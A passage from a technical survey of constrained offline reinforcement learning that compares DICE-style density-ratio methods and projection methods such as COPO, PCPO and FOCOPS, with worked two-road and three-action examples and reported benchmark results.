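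The model does not affect which prompts arrive, so $d(x,a)=p_0(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)$ with $p_0$ fixed. The visitation distribution is the policy multiplied by known numbers, so the two formulations are the same. Averaging two policies therefore averages their costs, unlike in the junction example. In a conversation with several turns, each response would affect the next prompt, and the flow constraint would matter again.

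Latham and Moharrami maximise one reward, minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_0$, while keeping a second reward above a floor. The two rewards can represent two groups of people, or two criteria such as safety and helpfulness. Taking the cost $C$ as the negative of the second reward, and $b$ as the negative of the floor, gives the best policy at each price:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\big((R(x,a)-\lambda C(x,a))/\alpha\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

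The normaliser $Z_\lambda(x)$ does the work of $\nu$, and unlike $\nu$ it needs no learning if there are few enough responses to sum over. What remains is a convex problem in one number:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big]+\lambda b.$$

With several constraints there is one multiplier for each, and the problem stays convex.

The curvature of this function is the average variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, divided by $\alpha$, and it equals the rate at which the expected cost falls as $\lambda$ rises. In the three-action problem at $\alpha=0.1$, the variance at the solution is 0.25, so an error of 0.01 in $\lambda$ changes the expected cost by 0.025. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the expected cost more sensitive to $\lambda$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the change becomes the jump between A and B that kept the primal-dual loop from settling.

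The learner has to estimate both rewards from comparisons. Latham and Moharrami assume that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward, and that rewards are linear in known features. Preferences depend only on these differences, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no preference. But it does change the average reward, and so can affect whether a policy meets the floor. An absolute floor is therefore meaningful only if the zero point of the reward scale is fixed, a problem that a floor relative to the reference model avoids.

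Errors in the two estimates have different effects. Let $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_C$ be the largest errors in the estimated reward and cost, and let $\Lambda$ be an upper bound on the multiplier. With high probability, the returned policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon_C$ plus an optimisation error that shrinks with the number of steps. Its penalised reward falls short of the optimum by at most

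$$\min\Big\{2\epsilon_R,\;\frac{\epsilon_R^2}{2\alpha}\Big\}+\Lambda\,\epsilon_C.$$

If both errors are 0.1, with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\Lambda=1$, the reward error contributes 0.017 and the cost error 0.1. Small reward errors matter little because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum, whereas a cost error shifts the limit. A cautious variant tightens the limit by $\epsilon_C$ and searches for $\lambda$ by bisection, keeping the endpoint that meets the tightened limit. Any policy it returns meets the true limit with high probability, but it returns nothing if it cannot find a policy with slack under the tightened limit.

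These guarantees require the reference model to give every response a positive probability, and they weaken when the comparisons contain little information about some features. They also assume that sums over all responses can be computed exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidates but not for free text generation.

In the main experiment, the policy therefore chose between two existing responses to each prompt, and was trained on about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The objective was to maximise safety, with a floor on helpfulness set at 70% of the available gain over the reference. On the training data, the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60, and the average helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just below the floor of −0.647. On about 7,000 test comparisons, the policy met the floor, and its safety score was almost the same as in training.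 All these scores come from the fitted reward models, so the experiment tests the optimisation, not whether people would find the chosen responses safer or more helpful.

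## Recovering a policy and a valid cost estimate from density ratios

A visitation-space method produces a weight $w(s,a)$ for each record. These weights determine both the policy and the cost estimate used to set $\lambda$. The policy in a state depends only on the relative weights of the actions there, so multiplying all the weights in that state by the same positive number changes the cost estimate but not the policy. The weights can therefore give a good policy and a badly wrong cost estimate.

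### Turning weights into actions

In a small problem, the policy can be computed exactly by multiplying $w$ by $d^D$ to get $d$, then dividing each entry of $d$ by the total for its state. With a finite dataset, the same calculation adds up the weights of the records that took action $a$ in state $s$ and divides by the total weight of the records from $s$.

With continuous actions the normalising sum becomes intractable, as Lee and colleagues note, so they use weighted behaviour cloning instead. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, and the weighted version counts each record in proportion to $w$:

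$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

If the policy can take any form, the maximiser is exactly the normalised policy above, so cloning does not need the data distribution itself. Ko and colleagues also avoid needing it, but by making the policy an explicit unknown.

In practice the policy is a network that can represent only some action distributions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single Gaussian spreads over all the actions with positive weight. Suppose the weights equally favour steering one unit left or one unit right around an obstacle. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean zero, so its most likely action is to drive straight ahead. Lee and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent both turns. Any remaining cloning error is a safety problem,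 because $\lambda$ was set for the weighted data and the cloned policy may exceed the cost limit.

### States left without a policy

A penalty such as $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ can reduce the weight of every action in a state to zero, even if the state is common in the data. Normalisation then divides zero by zero. In cloning, the records from that state contribute nothing, so the network's output there depends on what it learned from other states. Kim and colleagues show a grid world in which OptiDICE leaves some cells with no action.

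If the solution were exact, the agent would never reach such a state, but in deployment it might, because of an estimation or cloning error. Suppose the costly road in the two-road problem had an exit that some of the recorded drivers took. A solution that always takes the free road gives zero weight to every record from the costly road, including those of drivers taking the exit. The KL divergence keeps all weights positive, but they can be so small that these records hardly influence the network.

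### What semi-gradient updates learn

COptiDICE and OptiDICE are also hard to train on large problems. Their loss contains $\nu$ at both the current and the next state, and a record with positive weight pushes $\nu(s)$ up and $\nu(s')$ down. Networks often represent consecutive states similarly, so the two pushes can largely cancel. *ODICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes only the part of the next-state gradient that conflicts with the current-state gradient. Semi-gradient methods drop the whole next-state gradient and treat $\nu(s')$ as a fixed target, as fitted Q-iteration does.

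Kim and colleagues study a simple version, SemiDICE. With the penalised reward, it trains $\nu$ and an action-value function $Q$ by

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[\nu(s)+\alpha f_0^*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],$$

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(R-\lambda C+\gamma\nu(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

Here $f_0^*(y)=\max_{x\ge0}\,[xy-f(x)]$, which is $e^{y-1}$ for the KL divergence. The slope of $f_0^*$ at $(Q-\nu)/\alpha$ is the weight $w(s,a)$. Because $Q$ averages over next states, SemiDICE also removes the single-record bias that can make COptiDICE's cost estimate leave out rare hazards almost entirely.

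The change improved reward on D4RL, a benchmark without cost limits. Across nine of its robot-locomotion datasets, SemiDICE's average score was 75 and OptiDICE's was 49. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods in small random problems when both were tuned.

But the altered gradient leads to a different solution. In the exact method, setting the slope in $\nu(s)$ to zero makes the total visitation of $s$ equal to its inflow, and the inflow from other states enters only through the gradient of $\nu(s')$. Without that gradient, the condition becomes

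$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,d^D(s,a)=d^D(s),$$

where $d^D(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$ in the data. Writing $\pi^D$ for the data policy and dividing by $d^D(s)$ gives

$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi^D(a\mid s)=1,\qquad w(s,a)\ge 0.$$

These are the conditions for a policy correction, $w=\pi/\pi^D$. The product $w\,d^D$ has the action probabilities of the new policy but the state frequencies of the data, so it breaks the flow constraint unless the policy visits each state as often as it appears in the data. Xu, Li and colleagues proved the same result independently.

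SemiDICE also averages $\nu$ over the recorded states where the exact loss averages it over start states. Kim and colleagues show that this replacement is not to blame. If the data policy has the same start distribution, its own flow constraint gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\nu(s)-\gamma\nu(s')],$$

so the substitution is exact until the semi-gradient step discards the gradient of $\nu(s')$.

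The new solution has an advantage for extracting a policy because its weights in each state average to one under the data policy. They therefore cannot all be zero, so every recorded state keeps a defined policy. SemiDICE also approximately solves a problem in which the penalty applies only to action probabilities. In the two-road problem, this penalty is the 0.23 from the decision at the start instead of the full 2.3, so the same $\alpha$ permits a larger shift in the states visited.

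For estimating cost, the solution can fail completely. The table shows the policy that always takes the costly road.

| State and action | Cost | Data, $d^D$ | Policy correction | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, choose costly road | 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Start, choose free road | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| On the costly road | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 10 |
| On the free road | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

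The policy correction estimates the cost at $0.09\times1=0.09$, but the true cost is $0.09\times10=0.9$. The estimate equals the cost of the data because all the cost arises in a state where the agent has no decision to make. With a limit of 0.2, an algorithm that used this estimate would lower $\lambda$ towards zero even though the policy's true cost is 4.5 times the limit.

### How CORSDICE corrects the cost

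Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CORSDICE, keeps the policy correction, now written $w(a\mid s)$, and computes the factor that is missing. This is the state ratio $w(s)=d(s)/d^D(s)$, and the product of the two is the density ratio:

$$w(s,a)=w(s)\,w(a\mid s).$$

With $w(a\mid s)$ fixed, the flow constraint is a system of linear equations in $w(s)$, one per state:

$$w(s)\,d^D(s)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,w(s')\,w(a'\mid s')\,d^D(s',a').$$

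In the two-road problem, the equation for the start gives a ratio of 1. The equation for the costly road is $0.09\,w=0.9\,(0.1+0.09\,w)$, so $w=10$. The ratio for the free road is 0. Multiplying these ratios by the policy correction gives the last column of the table and the correct cost of 0.9.

In a large problem $P$ is unknown and there are too many equations to solve directly. CORSDICE therefore maximises $-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[f(w(s))]$ subject to the same equations. They have only one solution, so the objective cannot change the answer. What it does is make the problem convex in a way that yields a dual the learner can estimate from records. With a multiplier $\mu(s)$ for each equation, the dual is

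$$\min_\mu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\mu(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^D}\big[f_0^*(m_\mu(s))\big],$$

$$m_\mu(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[w(a\mid s)\,(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))\,\big|\,s\big],$$

and the state ratio is $w(s)=\max\{0,(f')^{-1}(m_\mu(s))\}$.

The average $m_\mu(s)$ is over both actions and next states, and it is the input to a non-linear function, $f_0^*$. Each record supplies only one action and one next state, so applying $f_0^*$ record by record can cause a large error, as in the two-road problem. With the KL divergence, the correct ratio of 1 at the start requires $m_\mu=1$. At the solution, the term inside the average is 10 for the 10% of start records that took the costly road and 0 for the others. Applying $f_0^*$ to the average gives 1, but applying it to each record and then averaging gives about 811.

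CORSDICE reduces this bias with an auxiliary function $A(s)$, which it trains to predict $w(a\mid s)(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))$ from the state alone. A regression with squared error learns the conditional average, so $A$ approximates $m_\mu$. The update to $\mu$ then holds $A$ fixed and minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\mu(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f_0^*)'(A(s))\,w(a\mid s)\,(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))\big].$$

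The noisy term now enters linearly, so if $A$ is accurate, single records give the right gradient on average. Kim and colleagues prove that an exact $A$ gives the same $\mu$ as the original dual. Errors in $A$ still cause some bias, though Kim and colleagues observed much less of it than with single records.

Each training step of CORSDICE does four things:

1. Update $\nu$ and $Q$ for the reward $R-\lambda C$, and compute $w(a\mid s)$.
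2. Update $A$ and $\mu$, and compute $w(s)$.
3. Update $\lambda$ as before, but with $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w(s)\,w(a\mid s)\,C(s,a)]$ as the cost estimate.
4. Update the policy by behaviour cloning with the weights $w(a\mid s)$.

The drawback is that the multipliers $\nu$ and $\lambda$ no longer minimise a single function, as they do in COptiDICE. In addition, $\lambda$ responds to a state ratio that lags behind the latest policy. The proof about $A$ does not cover this loop.

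The choice of weights in step 4 is debatable. Cloning with $w(a\mid s)$ keeps the records that show how to recover from unusual states. Xu, Li and colleagues object that it also uses the network's capacity on states that a good policy never visits, and that what the network learns there can affect its behaviour in similar states. Their algorithm, IDRL, computes the state ratio much as CORSDICE does, using an auxiliary function to learn $w(s)$ directly. It then deletes every transition whose full density ratio is zero and trains again on the rest.

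When they filtered with the policy correction instead, the average score fell from 90.8 to 56.8 on locomotion tasks and from 80.3 to 51.3 on maze tasks. They attribute the drop to fragmented trajectories. When a transition is deleted, the one before it has no recorded continuation, and its value is overestimated. CORSDICE deletes no transitions, so the experiment does not show that its cloning step is wrong.

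### Tests of the corrected ratio

To check what each method converges to, Kim and colleagues generated 300 random problems with 30 states and four actions. For each problem, they collected 30 trajectories from a policy halfway between optimal and random, fitted a transition model to them, and ran the algorithms on the model. Only OptiDICE and the corrected SemiDICE satisfied the flow constraint. The uncorrected SemiDICE instead satisfied the policy-correction conditions, as the theory predicts, and so did several related methods. ODICE generally satisfied neither the flow constraint nor the policy-correction conditions.

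They then tested the estimates on continuous robot tasks, where neural networks have to represent every learned function. The table gives the root-mean-square error between the estimated and measured discounted return of SemiDICE policies.

| Task | Policy correction alone | With the state ratio | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.62 | 20.70 | 58.08 | 78.61 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.58 | 26.44 | 162.81 | 57.92 |
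| Walker2d | 111.63 | 9.20 | 20.53 | 90.01 |

The state ratio removed between 70% and 92% of the error. DualDICE estimates the density ratio of a given policy from scratch, and on HalfCheetah it did worse than no state correction. IHOPE starts from the policy correction, as CORSDICE does, but finds the state ratio by training two networks against each other, which Kim and colleagues consider less stable than solving their convex problem. The comparison slightly disadvantages DualDICE, which needs an explicit policy and so also depends on the extraction step.

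These are errors in return, not cost. The same ratio multiplies both, but the estimate of a rare cost can depend on a few heavily weighted records even when the return estimate is good. The constrained benchmark gives more direct evidence about cost, with CORSDICE's average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks.

### Fitting the ratio for a given policy

CORSDICE estimates the cost of the policy implied by its weights, but the agent runs the clone. Estimating the clone's cost requires a method that can evaluate any policy, such as DualDICE. Methods of this kind test candidate ratios against a chosen set of functions and search for one that shows no flow violations on any of them. Their guarantees typically require the set to be rich enough to reveal the violations of every candidate ratio, a completeness condition that is hard to verify.

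van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, drop this condition. Their method, FORE, needs only a class of ratios that contains the true one or a close approximation. It starts with $w_0=1$ and draws an action $a'$ from the policy at each recorded next state $s'$. Each round then fits a function $h$ by

$$\min_h\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[e^{h(s,a)}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_0,a_0)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w_k(s,a)\,h(s',a')\big],$$

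where $a_0$ also comes from the policy, and sets $w_{k+1}$ to $e^h$ divided by its average over the data. The fit moves $w_{k+1}\,d^D$ towards the right side of the flow constraint, computed with the previous ratio.

An exact round multiplies the KL divergence from the true visitation distribution by at most $\gamma$, because the start term is the same for both distributions and passing them through the same transitions cannot increase the divergence between them. Fitting $h$ also minimises a KL divergence, so it does not undo this reduction if the class contains the true ratio and is convex in $h$.

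In the two-road problem, one exact round for the policy that always takes the costly road gives a ratio of 10 for that choice at the start, 0 for the other choice, and 1 on both roads. This is the policy correction, with its cost estimate of 0.09. One round gives the policy correction for any policy when the data satisfy the flow constraint, because it corrects the actions and leaves the state frequencies unchanged. Later rounds correct the state frequencies, and the estimate rises to 0.171, then 0.244, and comes within 0.01 of the true 0.9 after 43 rounds.

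FORE still needs the data to cover the policy, and its guarantee for the full ratio assumes that the ratio is positive wherever there are data. This assumption can fail in constrained problems, since a good policy may never enter a hazardous state that the data contain. If the states and actions the policy visits are known, the learner can restrict the data to them.

A more accurate ratio does not always give a more accurate estimate. In a test with 10,000 transitions and a linear system, FORE had the smallest error in the ratio. But when van der Laan and Kallus used the ratios to reweight rewards, FORE's error was 0.428, compared with 0.319 for a method that searches against a set of test functions and 0.543 for DualDICE.

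The ratio was more useful as a weight in fitted Q evaluation, the regression method that Le and colleagues use to estimate cost. Without weights, the method diverged, with an error of about 42,000. Weighting each record by FORE's ratio reduced the error to 0.052. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) develops this combination, which makes the regressions most accurate in the states the policy visits.

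When a policy can reach state-action pairs that the data doesn't cover, a variant of FORE counts only the visitation before the first such pair. It also reports the total $m$ of that visitation, which is 1 under full coverage. For a nonnegative reward, the estimate is cautious because it can only be too low. Underestimating a cost can make an unsafe policy look safe, so the missing share, $1-m$, must be assigned the highest possible cost. If the counted part costs 0.01, $m=0.95$ and no step costs more than 1, the true cost could be as high as $0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.06$.

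### Checking the flow before trusting the cost

There is little reason to trust a cost estimate, whichever method produced the weights, until the learner has measured how far the weights violate the flow constraint. With few states and a fitted transition model, the learner can do this by summing the absolute difference between visitation and inflow over all states.

For the policy correction in the two-road problem, the visitation of the costly road is 0.09 and the inflow is $0.9\,(0.1+0.09)=0.171$, a gap of 0.081. The free road has an equal gap in the other direction, so the total violation is 0.162. Dividing this by $1-\gamma$ gives 1.62, the bound on the cost error from the linear-programming analysis. Because these weights average to one, excess visitation in some states must equal the shortfall in others, which halves the bound to 0.81, exactly the difference between 0.09 and 0.9.

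In large problems the learner can choose a function $g$ of the state and compute

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,(g(s)-\gamma g(s'))\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[g(s_0)],$$

preferably on trajectories held out from training. For a true density ratio this is zero for every $g$, apart from sampling error. Setting $g=1$ everywhere tests only whether the weights average to one, and a policy correction passes. Setting $g$ to 1 in a hazardous region and 0 elsewhere is more revealing: for the costly road it gives −0.081.

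The most informative choice of $g$ is the policy's expected discounted future cost from each state. With this choice, the result equals the error in the cost estimate if the weights have the right action probabilities. In the example, $g$ is 9 at the start, 10 on the costly road and 0 on the free road, and the result is −0.81. In practice the learner has to fit $g$, so the result is only an estimate of the error. Subtracting it from the reweighted cost gives a form of doubly robust estimate. For the version with action values, van der Laan and Kallus bound the error by a product of the ratio's error and the value function's error, so accuracy in either one reduces the effect of error in the other. If the corrected cost is above $b$, the policy should not count as safe, even if the original estimate was well below $b$.

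## Projecting a reward-optimal visitation distribution onto the feasible set

COptiDICE and the primal-dual methods weigh reward against cost in a single optimisation. *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, da Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses two steps. Its algorithm, COPO, first finds a policy that maximises reward and ignores cost. It then finds the policy within the cost limit whose visitation distribution is closest to the first policy's.

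Let $d^R$ be the visitation distribution of the reward-optimal policy. The second stage solves

$$\min_\pi\;D(d^\pi,d^R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b,$$

where the designer chooses the distance $D$. COPO uses the undiscounted setting, so $J_C$ and $b$ are long-run averages per step. The full procedure has four steps:

1. If a reward-optimal policy collected the data, take $d^D$ as $d^R$ and go to step 4.
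2. Otherwise, run an offline algorithm that maximises reward. The experiments use AlgaeDICE, a DICE method for problems without cost limits.
3. Estimate the visitation distribution of the resulting policy, for example with DualDICE, unless the algorithm in step 2 already provides it.
4. Project $d^R$ onto the feasible set, using a dual form of the problem in which the policy remains an explicit unknown.

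This design is convenient because any offline algorithm for unconstrained problems can serve as the first stage, and only the projection has to run again if the cost limit changes.

COPO's first stage needs data that cover the reward-optimal policy, and data from careful operators may not cover it. COPO still has to estimate that policy's visitation distribution, and the projection then treats the estimate as exact.

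### Whether the nearest distribution is the best

Once $d^R$ is fixed, the projection does not depend on reward. For example, suppose the first stage in the three-action problem returns a distribution with 80% on A and 10% each on B and C. This is a plausible near-optimum, since learned policies often keep some probability on inferior actions. Its reward is 0.88 and its cost is 0.8, above the limit of 0.5.

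With the KL divergence as the distance, the projection is

$$d(a)\propto d^R(a)\,e^{-\lambda C(a)}.$$

B and C both have zero cost, so when the formula cuts A to 50%, it scales B and C up by the same factor. The resulting distribution is $(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25)$, with a reward of 0.7. This reward is below the constrained optimum of 0.9, and even below the 0.8 from always choosing B.

COptiDICE has almost the same formula, but with $(R-\lambda C)/\alpha$ in the exponent. On data with these frequencies and $\alpha=0.1$, it would reduce C's share to about 0.03% of B's and earn a reward of 0.9. As $\alpha$ grows, reward has less influence and the COptiDICE solution approaches the KL projection of the data.

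The cost limit cuts the triangle of distributions, creating an edge. The constrained optimum is at one end of this edge, but the point on it closest to corner A in Euclidean distance is the midpoint.

Other distances give different nearest feasible distributions. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far that probability moves, measured by a ground distance that the designer sets between state-action pairs. The table gives the nearest feasible distribution to the approximate $d^R$ above and to the exact optimum, which puts all its probability on A.

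| $d^R$ over A, B, C | Distance | Nearest feasible distribution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | KL | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Total variation | A at 0.5, B and C at 0.1 or more | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Wasserstein, B nearer to A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Wasserstein, C nearer to A | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 1, 0, 0 | KL | None at a finite distance | – |
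| 1, 0, 0 | Total variation | A at 0.5, B and C in any proportion | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Wasserstein, B nearer to A | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Wasserstein, C nearer to A | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 |

If the first stage succeeds completely, $d^R$ puts all its probability on A. Every feasible distribution puts at least half its probability on actions that $d^R$ never takes, so the KL divergence is infinite for all of them and cannot be used to choose a projection.

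The Wasserstein distance remains finite, but minimising it can reach the optimum only if the ground distance puts B nearer to A than C is. A finite distance also doesn't supply the missing data about B and C if the policy that collected the records always chose A.

Projection gives a loose guarantee on reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward of any $d$ is below that of $d^R$ by at most the total variation between them. The same holds for the Wasserstein distance if the ground distance between two pairs is never smaller than their difference in reward. Setting the ground distance equal to that difference would put B at 0.2 from A and C at 1, and the projection would then find the optimum in this example. Polosky and colleagues instead report that COPO works well where the ground distance reflects features that affect cost. If the ground distance depended only on cost, B and C would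 be equally far from A, and the projection could not choose between them.

Polosky's (2022) slides for *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* give the distance used in the experiments, which the paper omits. It is the Wasserstein distance plus the average of $\log d$ under $d$, a term that is lowest when $d$ is spread evenly. This sum is not a true distance, because $d^R$ need not be the nearest distribution to itself. If $d^R$ puts all its mass on A, and B is one unit from A and C is two, the minimiser without the cost limit puts only 67% of its mass on A. With the limit, it puts 50% on A, 37% on B and 13% on C, for a reward of 0.79.

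### When closeness is the aim

These objections to projection do not apply if $d^R$ is the behaviour to preserve. An operator may have a controller that works well for reasons no reward function captures, such as habits that other road users have learned to expect. When a new safety rule is introduced, the operator wants to comply while changing that behaviour as little as possible. The even split between B and C is then right, because it keeps their original proportions.

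The same applies when no reward is recorded, as in learning from demonstrations. But if the designer trusts the recorded reward and wants to maximise it within the cost limit, the second stage should keep reward in its objective.

### COPO on a grid and a walking robot

Polosky and colleagues first tested COPO on a 5×5 grid in which the agent starts in the middle. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each anticlockwise step along the outer edge and 0.5 for each anticlockwise step further in. Entering any cell in the leftmost or rightmost column incurs a cost of 1. The dataset has 1,000 trajectories of up to 250 steps from a uniformly random policy. They compared COPO with BPLC, the repeated-game method of Le and colleagues, running each algorithm for 100 trials at each of five cost budgets.

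Both algorithms met the cost limit at every budget. The table gives their average reward per step and their cost spread, which is twice the standard error of the cost per step. The last column is a reference value derived below.

| Budget | COPO reward | BPLC reward | COPO cost spread | BPLC cost spread | Reward from two loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.0074 | 0.0371 | 0.82 |
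| 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.779 | 0.0083 | 0.0452 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.0699 | 0.0400 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.866 | 0.0010 | 0.0328 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.901 | 0.0010 | 0.0323 | 1.00 |

COPO earned more at every budget, but two of the five budgets do not test the projection. A full lap of the outer edge has 16 steps, and 10 of them enter a costly column, so the reward-optimal policy costs $10/16=0.625$ per step. Budgets of 0.7 and 0.8 are above that, so the projection has nothing to correct. COPO's reward of 0.992 is what an agent would earn over 250 steps if it spent the first two reaching the edge. The results at these two budgets therefore compare AlgaeDICE with BPLC as reward maximisers, and they include COPO's two largest leads. COPO's average lead is 0.076 over all five budgets and 0.056 over the three that bind.

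At the binding budgets, COPO also earns less reward than the constraint allows. A loop around the inner ring of eight cells earns 0.5 per step at no cost. An agent that spends a fraction $q$ of its time on the outer edge and the rest on the inner loop, switching rarely, has a cost close to $0.625q$ and a reward close to $0.5+0.5q$. With a budget of 0.4, $q$ can be 0.64, for a reward of 0.82. COPO falls short of this strategy by 0.06 to 0.08, and the true optimum may be higher. One would expect such a shortfall from an objective without reward, though estimation error or the entropy term could also explain it.

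Polosky and colleagues present COPO's narrower cost spread as evidence that it is less sensitive to the particular dataset. The spread is narrower at four budgets, but at 0.6, the strictest test of whether a nearly feasible $d^R$ gets the right correction, it is 1.7 times the baseline's. The average in the paper's table includes this entry, so it is not a misprint.

If there were 100 trials, a spread of 0.0699 implies that the cost per step had a standard deviation of about 0.35 across individual runs. Polosky's slides give 10 random seeds for each experiment, which would make it about 0.11. In either case, individual policies could exceed the limit even when the mean is within it. The table shows only whether the limit was met, not the costs.

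The second experiment uses BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot controlled by four motor torques. Reward grows with the distance walked, and each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost. Here Polosky and colleagues skipped the first stage. They trained a reward-optimal policy online and sampled 10 independent datasets from it, so $d^D$ was already close to $d^R$. They also replaced fitted Q-iteration in BPLC with AlgaeDICE, because the original handles only discrete actions.

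With a budget of 0.35, both algorithms approached a similar reward after 7,000 training steps, but BPLC's policies incurred 10.4% more cost than COPO's. If COPO's cost were exactly at the budget, BPLC's would be about 0.386. This comparison is a fairer test of the projection than the loosest grid budgets. It also favours the projection, because it removes all error in estimating $d^R$ from other policies' data.

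Neither experiment compares different distances, and the paper leaves their effect to future work. This is a serious gap, given how much the choice of distance matters with only three actions. The paper also doesn't test the method on data collected by cautious policies, where the first stage would have the most trouble.

### Projecting after every small step

Projection works differently when the agent can keep collecting data. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) alternates two small policy updates. The first improves reward while keeping the KL divergence from the current policy below a small bound, and the second projects the result onto a linear approximation of the cost limit. The algorithm then runs the new policy to collect fresh trajectories and repeats both updates.

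Alternating small reward steps with projections lets reward influence the result again. In the three-action problem, suppose each reward step multiplies an action's probability by $e^{0.1R(a)}$ before normalising, and each KL projection then returns A to 50%. Starting from $(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25)$, the first step makes B slightly more likely than C, and the projection preserves that ratio. After 58 rounds, C is less than 1% as likely as B, and the policy is almost at the optimum. COPO projects only once, from a distant point, so it cannot improve reward along the boundary.

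The choice of distance still matters. PCPO's reward step moves the policy parameters in the direction $H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of reward and $H$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter change affects the policy. The projection moves them back along $L^{-1}a$, where $a$ is the gradient of cost. For a KL projection $L=H$, and for ordinary straight-line distance between parameters $L$ is the identity matrix. Training settles on the boundary when the two moves cancel:

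$$H^{-1}g\;\propto\;L^{-1}a.$$

With $L=H$, this reduces to $g\propto a$, which means that, to first order, no change can raise reward without raising cost. A constrained optimum normally satisfies this condition. With $L=I$, the condition is $H^{-1}g\propto a$, which generally holds at a different policy. Even repeated projection can therefore converge to a policy that isn't the constrained optimum if the projection and the reward step use different distance measures. In practice, though, a poor estimate of $H$ can give the KL projection the wrong direction. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, straight-line projection was better at meeting the limit, and KL projection improved reward more steadily.

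FOCOPS, from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, reverses the order. It solves the cost-limited improvement step first, without restricting the policy to what a network can represent. In this report's notation, with $\tau$ as a temperature and $A_R$ and $A_C$ as the current policy's advantages in reward and cost, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

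FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate $\pi^*$ by minimising a KL divergence. This step is also a projection, but onto the set of policies the network can represent rather than the feasible set. Its target already accounts for both reward and cost, so the step is more like the weighted cloning in COptiDICE than the projection in COPO.

Results for these methods are mixed. Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had about 3.5 times fewer violations and 15% more reward than CPO, an earlier method that handles reward and cost in one step. Zhang and colleagues object that PCPO does not consistently beat CPO. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, argue that projections such as FOCOPS's mainly enforce feasibility and do not preserve the constrained optimum. For FOCOPS, this should matter most where the network cannot represent $\pi^*$ well.

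The CSPO paper's own tests used a cost limit of 25. On the Ant and Humanoid robots, PCPO stayed well within the limit but earned rewards of 1,729 and 4,706, compared with 3,232 and 6,497 for CSPO. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS stayed within the limit and earned more than CSPO (2,871 against 2,008), but its cost was about 31 on two navigation tasks.

COPO presents its method as an offline counterpart to PCPO and FOCOPS, but an offline learner cannot collect fresh data. It could still alternate small reward steps and projections, but it would have to estimate the cost of every intermediate policy from the same dataset, and so would face the same coverage requirement as the primal-dual methods.

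### DexDICE: matching fast demonstrations where safe ones go

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, apply projection to a problem where closeness really is the aim. The learner has no recorded reward or cost. It has a few high-performing demonstrations that may be unsafe, a few safe ones that may be slow, and a larger unlabelled dataset. Let $d^P$ and $d^S$ be the visitation distributions of the high-performing and the safe demonstrations. DexDICE solves

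$$\min_d\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a)=0\;\text{ wherever }\;d^S(s,a)=0,$$

together with the flow constraint. The first condition is a support constraint: the policy may do only what the safe demonstrators did somewhere, but as often as it likes. If the safe demonstrations never incur any cost, it guarantees a cost of zero.
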